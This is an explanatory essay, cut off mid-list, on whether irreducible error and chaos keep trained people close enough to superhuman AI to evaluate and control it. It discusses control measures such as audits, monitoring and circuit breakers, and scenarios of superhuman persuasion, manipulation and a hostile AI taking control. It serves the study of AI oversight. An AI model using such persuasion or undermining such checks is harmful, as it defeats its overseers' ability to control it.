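# Whether diminishing returns to intelligence keep human judgment competitive with superhuman AI

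## The argument that noise keeps people close to any machine

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the idea that, past some point, more ability at a task improves results only a little. Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case, because two careful players always draw, however intelligent either one is. Chess is near the other end. Programs kept improving long after one first beat the world champion in 1997, and no person can now compete with them on equal terms. Most work that people care about, such as forecasting an election, running a company or treating a patient, lies somewhere in between, and researchers disagree about where.

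The disagreement bears on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because many proposals for keeping powerful AI systems under control give some part to human judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a system's forecast, plan or advice is any good. If AI systems become vastly better than people at these things, it is hard to see what the human check is worth. Several computer scientists have argued that in many areas this will not happen, because the world is too noisy for any system to get far ahead. Their argument has four steps:

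1. Many practical tasks have a floor of irreducible error. Part of the outcome depends on chance, or on facts that nobody has, and no predictor can get rid of that part.
2. Trained people are already near the floor.
3. So no system, however capable, can be far ahead of trained people on those tasks.
4. So people can still evaluate the work of such a system.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 almost by arithmetic. If a trained person's average error is 0.18 and the floor is 0.17, no machine can beat that person by more than 0.01. Anyone who rejects step 3 therefore has to reject step 1 or step 2, or point out that the person and the machine had different information. Step 4 needs the further premise that someone whose results are nearly as good as a system's can also tell whether the system's work is sound. The later sections test each step in turn, from what theory can establish about the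 floor to experiments in which people try to judge systems that outperform them.

### Two predictions from Narayanan and Kapoor

The best-known version of the argument appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology that spreads slowly through the economy and that people can control at every stage. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which a machine might one day stand as far above people as people do above other animals.

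Part of their reason is that people's power over the world comes from tools rather than biology, and AI is one more tool. They concede one human weakness, speed. A chess engine works through sequences of moves faster than any person can, so a player who teams up with one can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few tasks outside games depend on high-speed sequential calculation or fast reactions. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

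From this they predict that AI will "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others they expect a high irreducible error, which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", with human performance essentially at the limit. Then they commit themselves on two tasks:

- On forecasting, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical events, for example elections. They hold this particularly of teams, and especially of teams with "simple automated tools".
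- On persuasion, they make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The prediction's qualifiers determine what would refute it. "Meaningfully" allows a machine some lead, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human failings, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (a forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). If a machine beat every team of experts only because its probabilities were better calibrated, it would be unclear whether the prediction had failed.

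The restriction to self-interest similarly rules out persuasion experiments in which subjects lose nothing by agreeing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue on this ground that one set of tests reveals little about whether an AI system could talk someone into a dangerous act. Some subjects only had to report whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure.

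Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be far easier to control if it never gets meaningfully ahead of people who work with AI, and easier still if fears of superhuman persuasion prove groundless. Persuasion matters because a person cannot supervise a system that can talk them into anything.

They expect that requiring a person to approve every action would decay into a rubber stamp or lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits before deployment, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold, and the security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. Several of these would work regardless of how well the system forecasts elections, so if the forecasting prediction failed, it would damage the four-step argument but not defeat their whole case for control.

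### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They start from the horizon of a task, meaning how far ahead a prediction or plan reaches. They count a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for next week as a short-term product, since others can evaluate it on its own merits. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, since nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

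Their central claim is that returns to information-processing skill diminish as the horizon grows. Every method of prediction gets worse as it reaches further ahead. At short range, a sophisticated method has a large lead over a crude one, such as quoting the long-run average. But many real systems are roughly chaotic, so tiny unknown differences at the start grow into large ones, and from some finite horizon onward the sophisticated method does no better than the crude one. Their model is weather forecasting, and they suspect that macroeconomic forecasting behaves the same way. They also cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied forecasters through large tournaments. He advises forecasters to focus on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, on which no method beats chance.

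Barak and Edelman present this picture as plausible and call the graph that illustrates it a cartoon. Applying it to a company, they expect that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who has no AI tools, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any. They distinguish this executive from an AI adviser, which can explain each recommendation through some measure that people understand, for example by saying that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. The imagined AI executive follows a strategy with no such compact explanation, like a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly to the end before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would succeed in so unpredictable a world, or that sensible boards would accept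 them.

In this picture, at least, a small gap between people and the machine does not go with easy evaluation, which is awkward for step 4. People stay close to the machine on long-term tasks, which by Barak and Edelman's own definition are tasks whose results nobody can assess for years. The machine pulls far ahead on short-term tasks, where people can test the product. For example, a bridge designed by a system far better than any human engineer must still pass a load test, but a board can test very little of a ten-year strategy from a system barely better than a human executive.

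Barak and Edelman use the Swedish army's tests of young men at enlistment to argue that long-horizon jobs demand less raw cognitive skill. They take the following averages by occupation from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Mean cognitive score | Standard deviations above the population mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
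| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors and economists outscore politicians and chief executives but earn less than either group. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations above the mean, but they do not.

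The rows for chief executives show the opposite pattern. Cognitive scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and pay nearly triples. Barak and Edelman classify a job as long-horizon if its decisions have effects far into the future or on many people. A firm with 250 employees involves more people than a firm with 15, so on their account cognitive skill should matter less in running it, yet the men who run the larger firms score higher.

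*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) found the same pattern in a larger study of Swedish executives, which linked the enlistment records of more than a million men to data on who later ran a company. Chief executives scored above the population in cognitive and non-cognitive ability, and they were taller. The difference was larger in bigger companies and smaller in family firms. A later version of the paper reports that the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined, and that the traits have a close to linear relation with pay. If returns were diminishing, one would expect pay to rise more slowly at higher levels of these traits.

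Some of the findings by Adams and colleagues do favor Barak and Edelman. The traits correlate relatively weakly with pay and firm size, and chief executives differ from other highly skilled professionals most in non-cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits look necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

The Swedish evidence seems weak in both directions. Averages by occupation mostly reflect how people get into an occupation, since medical schools select on grades and company boards select on other things. The table has no data on whether a cleverer executive makes better ten-year decisions. Differences of one standard deviation among people also provide little evidence about a system far outside the human range.

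### Why the comparison is with people who have AI tools

Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compare AI with an aided human, meaning a person or team whose tools include AI. Barak and Edelman do so because they want to assess the danger of a hostile AI system taking control. Chess players may not consult an engine during a game, but people facing such a system would use every tool they have. It would have to overpower a humanity with its own AI engineers, code checkers and advisers, which is harder than overpowering today's humanity. They therefore imagine a contest between an all-AI firm and a firm with a human chief executive and AI staff. For Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the comparison is more a matter of principle, because they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help.

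Aid makes step 2 easier to defend, since a person with good tools will usually be nearer the floor than a person without them. But the comparison is meaningful only if the aid is limited. Someone who copies the AI system's forecast gets the same score as the system, so no AI could outperform a person with full access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording limits the aid to "simple automated tools", which suggests a spreadsheet or a program that averages polls, and presumably excludes the AI system the person is competing against. Barak and Edelman allow the human side only AI systems with short-term goals.

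Chess shows what happens without such noise. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and they presume this is because the human would now be superfluous. Such a team could still keep up with an engine playing alone, but only because of its own engine.

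That is enough to compete with the machine but not to oversee it. A supervisor learns something when she checks one AI system with the help of another, independent one. If she only asks the first system whether its own forecast is right, she learns nothing about whether it is, even though adopting that forecast makes hers exactly as accurate.

Step 2 is harder to defend when the human works without AI, and a machine can beat an unaided human while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands. *AI and Its Consequences*, a critical response to their outlook, contains a bet on such a contest. It gives a 60% probability that by the end of November 2026 AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people "working without AI assistance" at forecasting geopolitical events. A win over superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, would count if they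 had no AI help, but it would leave the original prediction open because it would only show something about unaided people. The second winning condition is a better score than well-regarded platforms such as Metaculus or Polymarket, which pool the forecasts or wagers of many people. Those people are free to use AI, so a win of that kind would bear much more directly on the original prediction.

The unaided figure still matters for control. It is the one to look at whenever the overseers have no AI system that they trust.

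### Headroom, and a floor that moves

Noise alone does not keep people close to a machine. Even when a task is full of chance, a machine can have plenty of room to outperform people if they make poor use of the evidence they have. Steps 1 and 2 together depend on there being little of what *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) calls headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. The essay lists limited headroom as one of several weak points in the standard case that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, but chess turned out to have a great deal, which nobody could have measured while people were still the best players.

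For forecasting, the standard measure of error makes the idea exact. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster states and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

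The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which does not depend on the forecaster. The second is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from the true one.

If each event in a large set has a 0.7 chance of happening, the best forecast anyone can make with this information is 0.7 every time, which has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22, only 0.01 worse. One who knows nothing and always says 0.5 expects 0.25. The gap between knowing nothing and forecasting as well as possible is therefore 0.04, and a trained person who says 0.6 has already closed three quarters of it. The four-step argument describes this situation.

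Suppose that new information, such as a set of good local polls, splits the events into two equal halves, one with a chance of 0.9 and the other with a chance of 0.5. The average is still 0.7, so the old forecast was not wrong. But a forecaster who can tell the halves apart expects a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the first and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second, which lowers the floor from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. The forecaster who still says 0.7 makes perfect use of what she knows but still scores 0.21. She is now 0.04 behind the better-informed forecaster, the same as her lead over the ignorant one.

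Irreducible error is thus the error that remains when a predictor makes the best possible use of a specified body of information, so it can change when the information changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase about the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon suggests that this error depends on the events alone. For elections that can hardly be right, since one more poll may move a candidate's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.95. There may be a minimum error that no obtainable information could reduce, but nobody knows what it is.

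This is the unstated condition in the arithmetic behind step 3. A team of experts may reach its own floor and still do worse than a system that has data the team lacks. Even public data can give a system this advantage. A system that reads ten thousand local news reports, when a team has time for fifty, in effect has a finer split of the same events.

The four steps also overlook that small gaps make evaluation by outcomes slower, contrary to what step 4 would lead one to hope. Compare the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.6. On any single event, the better one scores better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it does not. Her average lead is only 0.01, so someone judging the two only by outcomes would need about 340 independent, resolved questions before the lead reached two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

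### Whether the ceiling is at the human level

The fullest direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon learn to improve themselves and leave people far behind. Alexander and his colleagues accept step 1, that some domains have an irreducible error, but reject step 2 because they "just see no reason to place this at the human level".

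They suggest that the current human forecasting record is not the limit of what is possible, and compare treating it as one to concluding that the fastest runner's 25 miles an hour must be the speed of light. First, there is no single human level. Larger populations produce greater outliers, so the best of a hundred villagers will lose to the best of a million city dwellers, who will lose to the best in the world. Second, methods improve. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020, and each guess would have been too low. Third, evolution did not select for good Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had reached the best one possible.

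The analogy overstates the case. A run of broken records shows that earlier supposed limits were wrong, but records also get broken, by smaller and smaller margins, as performance approaches a real limit. In its reply, the AI Futures Project grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement, and that performance near the maximum is more plausible there than in, say, energy generation. The point about coincidence is still a good one, because anyone who puts the limit near human performance needs to explain why it would be there.

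Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They first objected that the reply argued against a biological limit, when their essay had rejected a biological view of human ability from the start and had never supposed that a savanna dweller could predict elections. They added that the irreducible error of forecasting is not fixed. It depends on the available data, since better polls make for better forecasts, and on training that helps people use the data. Some of that training may come out of research with AI, so advances in AI can improve human forecasting as well as AI forecasting.

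Their positive reason is that forecasting, they argue, has a relatively straightforward computational structure, so trained teams of experts with fairly simple tools can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze". In chess, by contrast, huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. If that is right, such teams are near the ceiling because forecasting does not have enough depth to reward a stronger player, just as careful players are at the ceiling of tic-tac-toe.

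This argument is better than the one in the original essay, but it makes it less clear which result would prove the prediction wrong, since the floor may fall and the human side may adopt new AI tools. The claim about computational structure is also still an assertion. Combining a few probabilities takes little calculation, but finding the relevant facts among millions of documents and judging which to believe may take a great deal, and speed matters for that work.

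Alexander took the prediction more seriously than his side's first reply might suggest. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he wrote that he had thought about it longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions "without being able to find any decisive refutation". He called it a great test case, and expected forecasting results to give a good idea of the answer within a year and to settle it within two.

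In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander tries to measure how much room forecasts have to improve. He opens with the case that little room is left, made by Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study of predictions about sports and box-office receipts. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%, which might mean that even the simple models were near the limit. Alexander answers that sports are a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even, and that other domains may have much more room. The markets improved on a guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points in sports, whereas professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, improve on the same baseline by 0.13.

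To estimate the ceiling on geopolitical forecasting, Alexander uses a scale on which professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. From three analogies with earlier advances, the last being the lead of chess engines over grandmasters, he estimates that the best possible forecaster would score 56, 65 or 85. In his example, a market of strong human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. A forecaster at those three ceilings would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. He says these are rough calculations, some done with help from AI, and he is only about 70% confident that AI will go far beyond the best people.

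The estimates are rough, but they show how much the dispute depends on the word "meaningfully". If a machine moves a well-informed probability from 50% to 54%, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that it does not "meaningfully" outperform people. If it moves the probability to 62%, that claim would be much harder to defend. Neither side has said where between 54% and 62% the difference becomes meaningful.

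In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI, which keeps the aided human at the center. The exception for discontinuities fits oddly with the argument from noise. If chance really holds forecasters near the floor, a machine that redesigns itself faces the same floor, and step 3 should need no exception for it. But Narayanan attached the condition to his framework as a whole, and much of that framework rests on how slowly institutions adopt new technology, a limit unrelated to noise.

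## Limits on prediction from chaos and scarce data

Step 1 of the four-step argument is that some error remains however able the predictor is. The best support comes from physics, because physicists can calculate how far ahead anyone could predict certain systems. Statistics also supports it, because even a highly intelligent predictor can estimate a probability only so precisely from a handful of past cases.

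### How chaos sets a horizon

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, with no randomness, and yet a tiny uncertainty about its present state grows exponentially on average (roughly the definition in Smith's *Predictability and Chaos*, 2003). The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average growth rate of a very small uncertainty over a very long time. If λ is 0.7 per day, the uncertainty multiplies by *e*^0.7, or about 2, each day.

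Suppose a forecaster knows the present state to within δ, and her forecast is useful as long as its error stays below Δ. If the error grows steadily at the rate λ, then after a time *t* it is δ*e*^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when δ*e*^(λ*T*) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial uncertainty δ, so better measurement extends it very little. Each halving of δ adds only the time errors take to double. If errors double every three days and the forecaster starts with a tenth of the error she can tolerate, she can predict about ten days ahead. Instruments 1,000 times more precise would give her another thirty days, and thirty more after that would require another factor of 1,000.

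The formula is a simplification. *Predictability*, a paper on chaotic and complex systems, calls it "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems. The growth rate is rarely steady, and λ describes infinitely small errors, while real errors and tolerances are finite. In an extreme example from Smith, uncertainty doubles at every step in one system, while in another it halves on nine steps out of ten and grows about 500,000-fold on the tenth. Both systems have the same Lyapunov exponent, but prediction is easy most of the time in the second.

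Smith concludes that chaos alone places few restrictions on practical predictability. He adds that someone with a perfect model could tell in advance which forecasts will be informative. Even in a chaotic system, then, a better predictor can improve her Brier score by recognizing which days are predictable and stating confident probabilities on those days and cautious ones on the rest.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

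Jeffrey Heninger calculated a prediction horizon in full for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. His example is an idealized pinball table with three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

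Two balls approach a disk of radius *R* on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With Heninger's numbers that is 5*d*, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by about five.

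An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ meters wide. An uncertainty of that size grows by a factor of 5¹² over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball would hit the next disk in the center, the other would miss it. The horizon formula gives the same answer, since λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and ln(0.02/10⁻¹⁰) divided by 1.6 is about 12.

By the same formula, placing the ball 1,000 times more precisely would add only about four bounces, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out even those. Pinning down the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the prediction after a similar number of bounces. Heninger also considers the ball as a quantum wave from the start. The wave spreads at the same rate as the classical uncertainty, so a full quantum calculation would end with some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the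 table.

Physics limits any intelligence to predicting 12 bounces. If a real player's equipment places the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter, the formula gives a horizon of only about three. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras or machining might predict, say, the eighth bounce better than people can. That advantage would come from the equipment, since the geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass.

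The pinball example is also about predicting the ball's path, not playing the game. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that an idealized table with no player cannot show how skilled even a human player could become. Heninger himself notes that professionals score mostly by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up predictable ramps, away from the chaotic part of the table.

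### A limit on any intelligence

The pinball calculation is part of a larger investigation. Heninger and Johnson (2023) introduce it in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, where they imagine a superintelligence with any amount of computing power and memory, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. They point out that people can be close to the best possible performance either because a task is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that nothing can do it well. Chaos makes some predictions this hard.

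Heninger and Johnson argue against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea that an intelligence that knew every force and every position could calculate the whole future. They answer that predicting a chaotic system requires perfect knowledge, and that approximate knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction. Instruments record a finite number of digits, computers round off, and outside forces intrude. Better engineering can reduce some of these errors, but not thermal and quantum noise.

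Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence can still be useful in a chaotic world. Even when nobody can predict a particular outcome, the statistics may be predictable. For example, no one can say whether it will rain on a given day next April, but records show how often it rains in April. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. The patterns are harder to find in some chaotic systems, where the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. They also say that many tasks undoubtedly still leave ample room to improve on human performance.

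Forecasters can sometimes estimate a useful probability far in advance, even when they can predict a system's exact state only a very short time ahead. This matters for the dispute about forecasting, because an election forecast requires a probability, not a detailed simulation of every voter.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, lists three reasons the argument may be weaker than it looks. Many important systems have so many variables that it is hard to prove when they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant. And it is sometimes possible to control which of several chaotic patterns occurs.

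Heninger and Johnson amend Barak and Edelman's claim that long-horizon work rewards cognitive skill less. They argue that the best possible performance may still require as much skill, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult, but that each additional unit of intelligence brings less benefit. They doubt Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. In their view, the argument shows that the gap is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. Heninger and Johnson are among the people who have thought hardest about chaos as a limit on AI, and they reject step 3 in its general form.

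AI Impacts' most speculative claims concern the human brain. *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that single neurons, small networks and sense organs can all behave either chaotically or regularly. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at retinas. Below 9 flashes a second, the neurons responded to each flash with the same pattern. Above 9, the pattern repeated only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 the response was chaotic.

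The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Electrical recordings clearly show chaos during epileptic seizures, when small differences double in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show it, because some kinds of noise look much like chaos. Nobody has shown that small differences are amplified all the way from atoms to behavior, though Heninger and Johnson think this is likely for some parts of the brain in some circumstances.

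If such a chain exists, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI system could not then manipulate someone by testing sentences on a copy until one worked. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how far human brainwashing has ever succeeded, but say they have not done so.

This would limit one method of manipulation, but it has little bearing on most predictions about people. A voter's choice may be predictable a year ahead even if her neurons are unpredictable a second ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that much human behavior is predictable, since not everything a brain does is chaotic and people have good rules of thumb for predicting one another. Chaos in neurons would limit the accuracy of election forecasts only if it made the results themselves unpredictable, and the brain research comes nowhere near showing that it does.

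### When better measurement stops helping

In the horizon formula, more precision always extends the forecast somewhat. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose 1963 model made chaos famous, argued in 1969 that extra precision helps less in some systems. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the difference. The 1963 model has only three equations, and one can predict it as far ahead as one likes if the initial error is small enough. The 1969 argument concerns fluids that move on many scales at once. A cyclone contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Errors in a cyclone's position double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still.

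To see the effect, Palmer imagines that forecasters can observe the atmosphere perfectly but must calculate with a model that divides it into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes removes the errors from the coarsest detail that the model used to miss. The errors that remain are in finer detail, where they grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

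7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

An infinitely fine model would therefore see only twice as far as the first one.

One can get the same result by changing the horizon formula. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a growth rate λ(δ) that depends on the size of the error, and adds up the time that the error spends at each size:

*T* = ∫ d(ln δ′)/λ(δ′), taken from δ to Δ.

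With a constant λ, this is the old formula. For fully developed turbulence, *Predictability in the large* finds that λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², so small errors grow very fast. Writing λ(δ) = *c*/δ² and working out the integral gives

*T* = (Δ² − δ²)/2*c*.

As δ shrinks to zero, *T* approaches a maximum of Δ²/2*c*. A forecaster whose initial error is a tenth of what she can tolerate already has 99% of the longest possible horizon. Instruments 1,000 times better would add only 1%, whereas under the old formula they would add thirty days.

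No one has proved that real fluids behave this way. Palmer notes that the question is tied to an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. But mathematicians have proved that for flow in two dimensions, a small enough initial error permits a forecast of any length. That seems to contradict Lorenz, whose model was two-dimensional.

*Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) reconciles the two results. Whether the finite limit arises depends on how the flow's energy divides between large and small scales. It arises only if the small scales have enough energy, as Lorenz assumed for the atmosphere. Forecasters could then avoid the limit only by resolving the motion down to the tiny scale at which viscosity smooths it out, which Leung and colleagues regard as practically impossible.

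Thermal noise makes forecasting past the finite horizon even less likely. According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), it would take an initial error so small that the random motion of molecules would swamp it. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) found that, in a simplified computer model of turbulence, this molecular noise alone makes the largest motions unpredictable within a few turns of the largest eddies. So the limit seems to hold in practice, even though the mathematical question is open.

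For turbulent systems, this result supports step 1 more strongly than ordinary chaos does, because a machine with far better instruments would gain almost nothing once its forecasts were near the prediction horizon. But the result depends on errors growing faster at smaller scales, and nobody has shown anything similar for elections, markets or companies.

### What twenty cases can show

Most practical forecasts have no equations behind them. The forecaster looks for similar cases in the past and counts. Suppose she wants to know how likely a certain kind of ceasefire is to collapse within a year. History offers 20 independent cases, and 10 of them collapsed. The natural estimate is 50%, with a standard error of

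√(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 40% or 60%. An AI system that counts the same 20 cases gets the same standard error. To halve it, one needs 80 cases, and to bring it down to one point, 2,500. If several of the ceasefires belong to the same war, the 20 cases are worth fewer than 20.

Chaos and scarce data can also combine to limit prediction. Smith reports a proof that imperfect observations of a chaotic system always leave some uncertainty about its present state, even for someone with a perfect model and an endless record of the past. Several present states fit all the observations, so the best possible forecast is a set of probabilities over those states.

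In problems where the answer is yes or no, the Bayes error rate is the lowest share of wrong answers that any rule can achieve from a given set of facts about each case, even if it knows exactly how those facts relate to the outcome. Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease. If a doctor and a machine know only the symptoms, neither can do better than answering "no" every time, which is wrong for 30% of these patients.

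Suppose a blood test divides these patients into two equal groups, in which 5% and 55% have the disease. The best rule is now to answer "no" for the first group and "yes" for the second. It is wrong for 5% of the first and 45% of the second, or 25% overall. The test lowers the floor by five percentage points, just as good local polls lowered the floor for the Brier score.

The Bayes error rate assumes that the predictor knows the true percentages. In practice she has to estimate them from a limited number of patients, which adds the sampling error from the ceasefire example. She may also use her data badly, for example by giving too much weight to a case she remembers vividly. More cases reduce the sampling error, and new kinds of facts lower the Bayes error rate. Thinking harder about the same data can only correct her bad use of it.

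However, "the same data" has to mean everything the predictor knows, which is seldom just 20 cases. Suppose truces in other regions and periods suggest that collapse rates for such agreements center on 50% and typically vary by about 10 points. Statisticians call this background knowledge a prior. This one carries as much information as 25 more cases, so the forecaster in effect has 45, and her standard error falls from 11 points to about 7.5. A system that has read about hundreds of related truces may have a better prior than a specialist who has studied these 20 closely.

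Experiments can overcome some limits on prediction that additional cases sometimes cannot. If patients who take a drug are also richer than those who do not, a larger sample of the same kind measures the difference in their health more precisely but doesn't show whether the drug or the wealth caused it. A trial that assigns the drug at random can separate the two explanations. But a ten-year follow-up takes ten years, so even a more capable system would have to wait for much of the information it needed.

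### Which limits could move

The laws of physics prevent the pinball player from predicting more than 12 bounces, but the doctor's 30% error rate would fall if someone developed a blood test. Only the physical limit gives any assurance about what future systems will be able to do.

Even in the atmosphere, where the physics is unusually well understood, it can be hard to tell which kind of limit applies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales. They conclude that these large-scale errors, rather than uncertainty spreading up from the smallest eddies, may often limit regional forecasts. Forecasters can reduce large-scale errors with better observations, so a forecast can fail well before it reaches the physical limit on predictability.

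No one has calculated a limit for geopolitics like the 12 bounces. The known limits there come from poor information, such as too few comparable cases, unreliable polls and decisions that leaders keep secret. New data can shift these limits, so they are weaker support than a fixed limit would be for the argument that people will stay competitive.

Neither kind of limit shows how close people are to it, which step 2 depends on. The pinball calculation gives 12 bounces whether the best human players manage three or eleven, and the Bayes error rate is 30% whether doctors are wrong about 31% of these patients or 45%. Measuring how close people are requires comparing them with another predictor. If a machine with the same information does clearly better, people were not at the limit. If it only ties with them, that is weaker evidence that they were, because both could be far from it.

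## Why limited prediction does not always limit results

Even if prediction error has a floor, step 3 of the argument, that no system can be far ahead of trained people, follows only if "ahead" means more accurate. People who worry about powerful AI mostly care about results, such as money made, diseases cured or conflicts won. An agent that predicts no better than its rivals can still get better results if it adjusts as it goes, repeats a slightly favorable bet thousands of times, works faster or in more copies, or tries many things and keeps the one that works.

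### Steering a system that nobody can predict

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson said von Neumann was wrong about controlling unstable processes, because a small push to a chaotic system only produces another chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's view as the traditional wisdom until 1990.

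Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, then showed that small pushes can work after all. Their method depends on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the system never settles on one, but it keeps wandering close to them. The method has four steps:

1. Record the system's motion, find some short periodic orbits in the record, and pick the one that gives the best performance.
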